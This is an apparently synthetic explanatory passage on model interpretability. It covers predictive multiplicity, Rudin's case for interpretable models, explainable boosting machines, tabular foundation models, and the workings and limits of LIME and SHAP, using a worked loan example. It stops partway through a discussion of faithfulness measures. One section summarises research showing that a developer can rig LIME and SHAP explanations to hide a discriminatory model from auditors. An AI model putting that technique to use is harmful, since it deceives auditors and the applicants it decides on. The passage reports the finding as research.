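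In the broadest comparison of the two families, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) applied 19 techniques to the records of 3.6 million English patients. All of them were about equally good at distinguishing patients who later developed cardiovascular disease from those who did not. Yet patients with a risk of about 10% under QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, had a risk of 2.2–5.8% under one logistic regression, 2.9–9.2% under a random forest and 2.4–7.2% under a neural network. Of the patients above a 7.5% threshold under QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below that threshold under another model. Some of this disagreement is error, because the logistic models and most of the machine-learned ones underestimated risk by treating patients who had left their practice as having stayed healthy.

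*Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compares QRISK3 with another classical model that allows for differences between medical practices. The second model moved 19.7% of patients with a QRISK3 predicted risk of 8.5–9.5% above the 10% treatment threshold, and 24.4% of those at 10.5–11.5% below it.

Models that perform almost equally well can still agree on most predictions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 points scorecards that performed almost equally well, using the records of people leaving prison in Catalonia. Two scorecards picked at random agreed 91% of the time, even though their weights varied widely. By the paper's formula, 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time could agree in as few as 54% of comparisons. About 30% of people got conflicting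 predictions from at least some of the scorecards, mostly people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the scorecards agreed partly because they had to meet extra requirements, such as never lowering the risk for an adverse fact and keeping error rates similar across groups.

They also tested giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 models. Compared with a single scorecard built only for accuracy, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A lender could adopt the same policy, but it would make more bad loans.

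Most reasonable models would probably refuse the applicant, at 47.5% against a cut-off of 20%, but their reasons might differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where equally good models reach the same decision about a person by relying on different inputs. One model might refuse the applicant mainly for late payments and another mainly for card utilisation. The paper compares post-hoc attributions to find such cases, but cautions that different attributions don't prove that the models work differently inside.

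### What remains of the contrast

*Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) recommends treating linear regressions as no easier to explain than complex models. This recommendation is right when the lender uses coefficients to explain why borrowers default. Collinear inputs, missing variables and rival models undermine such explanations for both regressions and boosted trees, so the lender can't present either model as the one correct account of its customers.

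The calculation in a small regression is easier to inspect than the one in boosted trees. A credit officer who reads a two-column regression can see a weight of −0.5 on last month's utilisation, ask where it came from, and object before the lender uses the model. Boosted trees trained on the same two columns could treat last month's utilisation in the same way, but the pattern would be spread over thousands of leaf scores. The officer would find it only by testing the model on borrowers whose balance had changed sharply. The regression has this advantage only when its inputs are few and clear enough for someone to notice an odd weight. A regression on hundreds of engineered columns is still exact arithmetic, but it loses most of this advantage.

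## Whether accuracy requires giving up transparency

The lender can read its regression because it has only three inputs, whose effects add up. That simplicity may also make it less accurate than boosted trees, in which case the lender makes more bad loans and turns away more good customers. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a readable model loses, and about whether it has to lose any.

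### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and other organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, not black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

A post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because the lender could then use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't know whether theirs is wrong. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's decisions may rely on different inputs. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, but Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

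The other premise is that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when each column of the data means something by itself, as "late payments" does. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain how it worked. Rudin's team entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. The interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

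Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist for other problems too because of predictive multiplicity. If limited data allow many different models of about equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. This doesn't prove that such a model exists for a given problem, and a very large dataset may rule out more of the candidates.

Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers about each person, and if clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

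Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed high-stakes decision. Rudin also concedes that a company can hardly charge for a three-line rule, and sees policy as the only answer to that problem.

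The premise about explanations is too sweeping. A statement such as "This applicant would have been approved with no late payments" can be exactly true of a boosted-tree model without describing the rest of the model. The premise about accuracy depends partly on what counts as interpretable. Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. But she also wants each field to have its own, broad definition of interpretability, and a broad enough definition makes her claim hard to refute. The claim is easier to test with particular models.

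### Curves, rules and points

Logistic regression belongs to a larger family called additive models:

log-odds of default = baseline + f₁(card utilisation) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(years in job)

In the regression, each f is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced, learns the shape of each f from the data. It boosts small trees, as XGBoost does, but each tree uses only one input. The first tree uses card utilisation, the second late payments and the third years in the job, and then the cycle starts again. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) calls this a round-robin. The trees for each input add up to one stepped curve that a person can look at.

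Suppose the lender sets its curves to zero at the average applicant's values and the baseline to −2.9. The refused applicant gets 0.6 for using 80% of the card limit, 1.5 for two late payments and 0.3 for one year in the job. With the baseline, the total is −0.5, which is a default probability of 37.8%, so the lender still refuses. If the curve gives 1.1 for a single late payment, the first one counts nearly three times as much as the second. The regression has a single coefficient of 0.7 for late payments, so it has to add the same amount for each.

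The algorithm can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. Part of an input's effect can then move between its own curve and a pair term without changing any prediction, so the split between them is ambiguous. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a "purification" step that fixes where each effect belongs. The number of terms is a harder problem, as it is for regressions. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that 300 inputs produce at least 300 terms. The curves also lacked the easily computed standard errors of a regression until Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derived a way to compute them without repeated retraining.

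A rule list is a short chain of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

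share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is justified only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Greedy tree-growing methods may produce 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of the possible rule lists without checking them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

An analyst can make a scorecard, like the points version of the lender's model, by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, but rounding tends to reduce accuracy. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty for each input used. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a scorecard by hand.

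### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

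A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than the average pneumonia patient. A hospital that used this rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them that treatment.

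The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and looked safe for the same reason. So they chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a weight they could see and change. Ordinary accuracy testing would not have helped, because the patients in the test set had received the same care, so the misleading pattern improved the score.

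Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 single-input terms and ten terms for pairs of inputs to data from 14,199 of these patients. The model contained the asthma pattern and two similar ones, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, that the original project had missed. A doctor could delete or redraw the curve for any of these patterns. The table gives the AUC of each method on this problem and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

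| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model lost no accuracy here, but someone with medical knowledge had to read its 56 graphs. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, far too many to read this way, so Caruana and colleagues looked only at the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. Deleting the asthma curve may also leave some of the pattern in related inputs, such as wheezing.

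### Comparisons on tables of data

The idea that simple models do nearly as well is older than Rudin's paper. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's earlier finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

The best-known medical evidence is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and learned models from studies published in 2016 and 2017. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, for example because the researchers had tuned a model on the test data, the learned models did better by enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was zero. If logistic regression had an AUC of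 0.80, the confidence interval for that difference would put the learned models between about 0.77 and 0.83.

That result is now dated. The median study had 1,250 patients, most of the neural networks had one hidden layer, and the review left out images and other high-dimensional data. But small clinical datasets still produce similar results. In *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, regressions had an average AUC of 0.83, while machine-learned models averaged 0.81 and varied much more.

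Learned models have a clear lead on larger benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. With tuning, the boosted-tree library LightGBM scored 1,532, the explainable boosting machine 1,292 and linear models 919. LightGBM would therefore beat the explainable boosting machine about 80% of the time, though the margin could be tiny. If each method matched the best one on every dataset, LightGBM's error would fall by 8.3% on average, the explainable boosting machine's by 14.4% and linear models' by 30.6%. By this measure, the explainable boosting machine, which replaces a linear model's straight lines with learned curves and adds a few pairwise interactions, closes about three-quarters of the gap between linear models and boosted trees.

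Rudin would object that the benchmark uses fixed tables, so the linear model gets no help from an analyst who studies the results and reworks the inputs. The objection is fair for a bank with a good credit team, but less so for a bank that would run the software as supplied.

Since then, pretrained tabular networks such as TabPFN have overtaken boosted trees. TabPFN's developers train it once, on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives the network its whole file of past loans and the new application, and gets back a probability without fitting anything. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, ranks the model first of 89 methods on TabArena, where its strongest version beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons. Tuned conventional networks still did better on large tables and on tests that involve new groups or later periods. Performance on later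 periods matters to a lender because it always uses past loans to predict how new ones will turn out.

Other results show smaller and less consistent gains. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 led XGBoost on small medical tables, such as one on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), but trailed on the intensive-care databases MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

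*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and a similar network, TabICLv2, did best on average, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults rare. Regulators and banks still use logistic regression as an important reference model, while lenders that want the most accurate scorecard usually combine boosted trees with post-hoc explanations.

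These networks also widen the gap in transparency. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and produces no equation or set of trees for the lender's loans. Instead, the network uses the whole loan file to make each prediction. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside an earlier version, but describes researchers' understanding of such models as very limited.

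### What readable rules cost in kidney allocation

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a ranked order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can depart from the order for a kidney that looks hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients at the top. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

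They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to skipping the order needlessly. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for skipping it, so the kidney should stay in order when p is at least two-thirds.

XGBoost classified 81.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys correctly, compared with 78.8% for a single decision tree and 75.8% for logistic regression. The regression had only five inputs, while the other two models could use the full donor record, so its lower accuracy is weak evidence about regression as a method.

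The readable system combined the single tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each rule, the researchers computed a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys matching the rule that were accepted early. The system used a rule to decide a case only if the rule's whole interval lay above or below two-thirds. When the tree and the forest rules conflicted, or neither gave a certain enough prediction, the system referred the kidney for individual review, with XGBoost standing in for the human reviewer.

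| Who settled the case | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Passed on for review | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

The rules resolved 93.5% of cases, and the average decision cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one set of rules settled. If the system acted only when both agreed, the extra cost would fall to 3.1%, but reviewers would have to look at about one kidney in five.

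In return, reviewers get 113 rules they can check. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare these rules with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of the eight steered kidneys with signs of acute injury away from the normal order, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys need not do worse after transplant. As with asthma, the models had learned doctors' past practice. The audit was exploratory, and clinicians still need to review its proposals.

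Pollack and colleagues say it is well known that interpretability means giving up some accuracy, a belief that Rudin calls a myth. Their result measures only the accuracy lost by using these particular rules. They didn't test an explainable boosting machine or an optimised rule list, and either might have come closer to XGBoost's accuracy.

### From accuracy to decisions

The kidney system was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, which amounts to nearly 300 more wrong choices among the test kidneys. Of 2,738 good-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, it flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. The difference of 159 is an upper limit on the transplants lost, since hospitals may still decline a flagged kidney.

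The invented lender can make a similar estimate. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants a year, and its regression misclassifies 1,000 of them while boosted trees misclassify 900. Its 20% cut-off makes sense if a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, because the expected loss at that risk (0.2 × 4) then equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1). If a repaid loan earns $1,000, the regression's 100 extra mistakes cost between $100,000, if all are good customers turned away, and $400,000, if all are defaults. The lender can compare this range with the cost of building, checking and explaining the more complex model.

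However, because of predictive multiplicity, the switch may change the decision for far more than 100 applicants. It could change as many as 1,900 decisions if the two models are wrong about entirely different people.

These figures support Rudin's weaker proposal better than her stricter one. "Equally accurate" is hard to define when a one-point gap can be worth $400,000 or can disappear in next year's data, but any lender can fit an explainable boosting machine to its own loans and report the difference in accuracy.

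### Images, sound and language

The small gaps in accuracy all come from tables in which each column is meaningful on its own. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. If a photographed bird moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes while the bird stays the same, so a regression with one coefficient per pixel has no stable pattern to fit. Sound recordings have the same problem, as does text, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning the uncontested state of the art in language and vision, and Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal for raw images and speech.

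For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network. One design compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to name the species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built on. A person can follow the final sum and see which parts the network matched, but the network still computes each similarity in layers that nobody can interpret.

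A lender can face the same limit if it uses applicants' letters or the text of their bank statements. It could have a language model turn the text into a few named facts, such as "irregular income in the last six months", and feed those into a scorecard. The scorecard would stay readable, and a credit officer could check each fact against the original text. But the lender would still not know how the language model classified the income as irregular.

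## Dividing one output among its inputs

Suppose the lender replaces its regression with a learned model, such as boosted trees. The average applicant still gets a score of −2.9, but the refused applicant now gets 0.5, a default probability of 62%. The gap between them is 3.4 in log-odds. A regression's coefficients split such a gap among the inputs, but the learned model has none, so an attribution method has to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and work out a split from the results.

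Three inputs give eight versions. In each, the inputs named in the table have the refused applicant's values (80% utilisation, two late payments, one year in the job) and the rest have the average applicant's.

| Inputs with the refused applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −2.9 |
| Utilisation | −2.4 |
| Late payments | −1.9 |
| Time in job | −2.7 |
| Utilisation and late payments | 0.1 |
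| Utilisation and time in job | −2.0 |
| Late payments and time in job | −1.5 |
| All three | 0.5 |

High utilisation alone adds 0.5 to the average applicant's score, and two late payments alone add 1.0, but together they add 3.0. The extra 1.5 comes from the combination, and an attribution has to assign it somewhere.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a small linear model to the learned model's behaviour around one case. It works on any model, because it only needs the outputs. LIME describes the case as a set of switches, each of which is on when an input has its real value. It turns off random selections of switches, runs the model on each variation, and gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original. It then finds the simple model g that minimises

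Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the learned model's output for a variation z, and g(z) is the output of the simple model, whose coefficients are the explanation. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting g to a fixed number of inputs.

The loan applicant has only eight variations, so LIME could use all of them without sampling. If each switched-off input halves a variation's weight, the coefficients are 2.04 for late payments, 1.54 for utilisation and 0.38 for time in the job. They add up to 3.97, more than the gap of 3.4, and the linear model gives the applicant a score of 0.34 instead of 0.5. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 1.80, 1.30 and 0.35. As the weight concentrates on the closest variations, the coefficients approach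 2.5, 2.0 and 0.4. Their order stays the same, but their sizes depend on the choice of weighting, which has no correct value.

LIME can still expose gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test accuracy didn't reveal the fault because the test posts contained the same telltale words.

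In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the learned model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, every linear model may fit poorly, though LIME can report how good the fit is. Because LIME samples randomly, two runs may also give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

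### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's arbitrary weights with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, their method, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

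The loan applicant's three inputs can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Utilisation adds | Late payments add | Time in job adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, late payments, time | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Utilisation, time, late payments | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Late payments, utilisation, time | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Late payments, time, utilisation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Time, utilisation, late payments | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
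| Time, late payments, utilisation | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.28 | 1.78 | 0.33 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 3.4. The general formula reaches the same result without listing the orders:

share of input i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one input and 1/3 when it contains two. Utilisation's share is therefore 0.5/3 + 2.0/6 + 0.7/6 + 2.0/3 = 1.28.

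Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties. Local accuracy requires the shares plus the baseline to equal the model's output. Missingness requires a switched-off input to get a share of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that late payments add at least as much as before in every combination, their share does not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's coefficients of 2.04, 1.54 and 0.38 do not satisfy local accuracy. Kernel SHAP, a version of LIME with different weights, recovers the Shapley values. For three inputs, it forces the linear model to match the scores for "none" and "all three" exactly and weights the other six variations equally.

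Under the axioms, each input gets half of the 1.5 that arises from combining high utilisation with late payments. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the trees don't determine it.

In a linear model, an input's share is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For the original regression, this gives 1.0, 1.4 and 0.4, the same split as before.

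### Computing the shares

The number of versions doubles with every input. Three inputs need eight versions, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Each version may require many runs of the model, because SHAP usually fills in the switched-off inputs from a sample of other applicants instead of one average applicant. Most software therefore samples the versions too. With 500 sampled versions and 100 other applicants, explaining one decision takes about 50,000 runs.

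Shapley values are faster to compute for tree models because the score is a sum over leaves. Each input's share is therefore also a sum over leaves, and in a tree with six levels each leaf depends on at most six inputs, which gives at most 64 combinations per leaf. The lender's 300 trees have 19,200 leaves, so the total is at most about 1.2 million small calculations, however many columns the loan file has. For boosted trees, Shapley values are thus easier to compute than the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

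This shortcut works on the log-odds scale when the method treats the inputs as independent. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) examines other cases and proves that, for independent inputs, computing the shares is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. It is at least as hard because the shares add up to the applicant's output minus the average output, so anyone who has the shares can work out the average.

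The average log-odds score in a logistic regression is easy to compute because it equals the score of the average applicant. This shortcut fails for probabilities. Two applicants with scores of −4 and 0 have an average score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%, but their individual probabilities of 1.8% and 50% average 25.9%. Computing the exact average probability over every combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs may require going through about a billion cases. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that a fast general method could also be used to count the ways of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, a problem for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Exact Shapley values can therefore be intractable for a logistic regression, the standard example of a transparent model, if the lender wants them in percentage points.

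This is not a problem with three inputs. The original regression's shares are 15.1, 21.1 and 6.0 percentage points, which add up to the rise from 5.2% to 47.5%, apart from rounding. For larger models, sampling gives approximate answers, and a lender can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds.

Dependence between inputs is harder to avoid. If all the inputs depend on one common factor, such as a recent job loss, exact shares can be intractable to compute even for a model that outputs one of its inputs unchanged. They are also intractable in general when the method takes the dependence directly from the file of past applicants. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that the version of the widely used TreeSHAP algorithm that estimates dependence from the trees can't be both fast and exact for the problem it was designed to solve.

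### Reference applicants and correlated inputs

The uniqueness proof holds only once someone has decided what "switched off" means. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a borrower who also has two late payments but is otherwise average. That borrower scores −1.9, so the gap shrinks to 2.4. Utilisation now accounts for 2.0 of it, time in the job for 0.4, and late payments for nothing. The main reason for the refusal has changed from late payments to utilisation, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations satisfy the axioms, so the shares are an incomplete explanation unless the lender also names the reference.

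Correlated inputs raise a similar problem. Suppose a model has columns for this month's and last month's utilisation, which always match, and its trees use only this month's. High utilisation adds 1.0 to the score. One version of SHAP fills in a switched-off input independently of the others. It gives this month's figure the full 1.0 and last month's nothing, which matches the trees, but it runs the model on borrowers who don't exist, such as one with 80% this month and 30% last month. The other version fills in only values that fit the inputs still switched on. Knowing last month's figure is then as good as knowing this month's, so each gets 0.5, and the applicant's explanation lists last month's utilisation as counting against them even though the model ignores it.

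Retraining makes this worse, because two equally accurate models may rely on different columns, as the two regressions with different utilisation weights did. If the lender's new model relies on a different column from the old one, a faithful ranking of the inputs has to change. A fixed ranking will be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two columns tied, in which case it is incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. The proof, which a computer has checked, takes four lines and assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different columns.

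### Disagreement and manipulation

Analysts who apply several explanation methods to one decision often get conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

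All but one of the 25 said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, they compared which inputs were most important, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these comparisons. If one method's top three inputs are late payments, utilisation and time in the job, and another's are late payments, income and utilisation, the "feature agreement" is two-thirds. The "rank agreement" is one-third, because only late payments have the same position in both.

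Tests of six methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement is common. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either used an arbitrary rule to choose between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. These samples are small, and two methods can disagree because they measure different things. But the applicant receives only one explanation, usually without being told what it measures.

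A lender could also exploit this freedom. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors showing that a developer can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods run the model on artificial mixtures of applicants, which often look different from real applicants. A developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to the mixtures, so that the explanations describe the harmless rule.

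In the example with two matching utilisation columns, no real borrower has 80% in one column and 30% in the other, so the developer can set the model's output for such cases to anything without affecting any decision. The version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent uses those outputs to compute the shares. By choosing them, the developer can move the whole 1.0 from one column to the other, or give one column 3.0 and the other −2.0. An auditor who sees only the explanations will not detect this.

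### What a share does not tell the applicant

An input's share can differ from the amount the score would fall if the applicant fixed that problem. The first table shows that bringing utilisation down to the average lowers the score from 0.5 to −1.5, a default probability of 18%. This is below the 20% cut-off, so the lender would approve the loan. An applicant who instead subtracted utilisation's share of 1.28 from 0.5 would get −0.78, or 31%, and wrongly conclude that the change wasn't enough. Likewise, subtracting the share for late payments suggests a probability of 22% and another refusal, but the model's output without them is 12%.

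Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this confusion can be as bad as possible for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input's share depends only on that input's own term. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one.

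A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. If the lender used only utilisation, completeness would require its share to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, or 3.4. The score might still be rising at 80% utilisation in one model, but have peaked at 70% and be falling by 80% in another. If the two models agree on the applicant's score and on the average, the share is 3.4 in both, even though a small cut in utilisation would help the applicant under the first and hurt them under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, some model has both, because its scores for other people can be chosen to produce that share.

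Suppose an auditor sees only the share and must say whether the score rises or falls with utilisation near the applicant. If the auditor's rule is right at least 70% of the time for every model in which the score rises, it is right at most 30% of the time for some models in which the score falls. Ignoring the share and answering "rises" at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with any behaviour elsewhere, which includes neural networks of moderate size but not linear models. It also concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions work better on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They then used attributions to predict whether raising an input slightly would increase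 the output. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tables, which makes sense because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, no method did much better than chance.

Their remedy is to test the model directly. For a model with ten inputs whose output can't change too abruptly, it takes about 20,000 runs to determine with 90% reliability whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. Answering a single question, such as "what if this applicant had no late payments?", takes one run, and the answer is called a counterfactual explanation.

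### Explanations that rule nothing out

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still useless, as in "The lender refused you because your score was 0.5." Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, therefore tested explanations by how much they reveal about the model.

Many models of a given type, such as decision trees, could give an applicant a score of 0.5. An explanation of the score rules out those that would have produced a different explanation, and it is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a group can match labels assigned at random to other cases. If the remaining models can match random labels as well as the original group could, the explanation puts no useful limit on how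 the model treats anyone else.

By this standard, Shapley values reveal nothing about decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the average output, SHAP uses the model's outputs only for mixtures that share at least one value with the applicant. Another applicant might have 79% utilisation, three late payments and two years in the job. A deep enough tree can put that person in a separate leaf and approve or refuse them without changing the first applicant's shares. The result holds even for additive models with curves built from such trees, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. Similarly, a model's slope at one point reveals nothing about smooth functions in general, since the function can bend just beyond that point.

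Shapley values become informative if the trees have a maximum depth, and slopes become informative if their size and rate of change are limited. The developer can also provide a stronger explanation. This could be slopes with a guarantee that they change only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant, or a rule with no exceptions, such as "the model refuses everyone with at least two late payments and utilisation above 70%". Günther and colleagues show that such a rule is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, because it covers a whole region of applicants.

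The proof doesn't cover the lender's model, because its 300 trees have six levels each and so don't belong to the unlimited class. Günther and colleagues' negative results also concern models that no ordinary training run would produce. They treat informativeness as all or nothing, so the explanations in their positive results may reveal very little, and they say the next step is to measure how much an explanation reveals. The lender can conclude from the paper that a list of shares means more when it comes with facts about the model, such as the depth of the trees.

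### Measuring faithfulness

How faithful the attributions of a particular trained model are is then a matter for measurement, and researchers have proposed many measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known ones:

- Infidelity changes the inputs, predicts the resulting change in output from the attribution, and averages the squared errors. If utilisation falls to the average, the Shapley value predicts a drop of 1.28. The real drop is 2.0, so the squared error is about 0.5.
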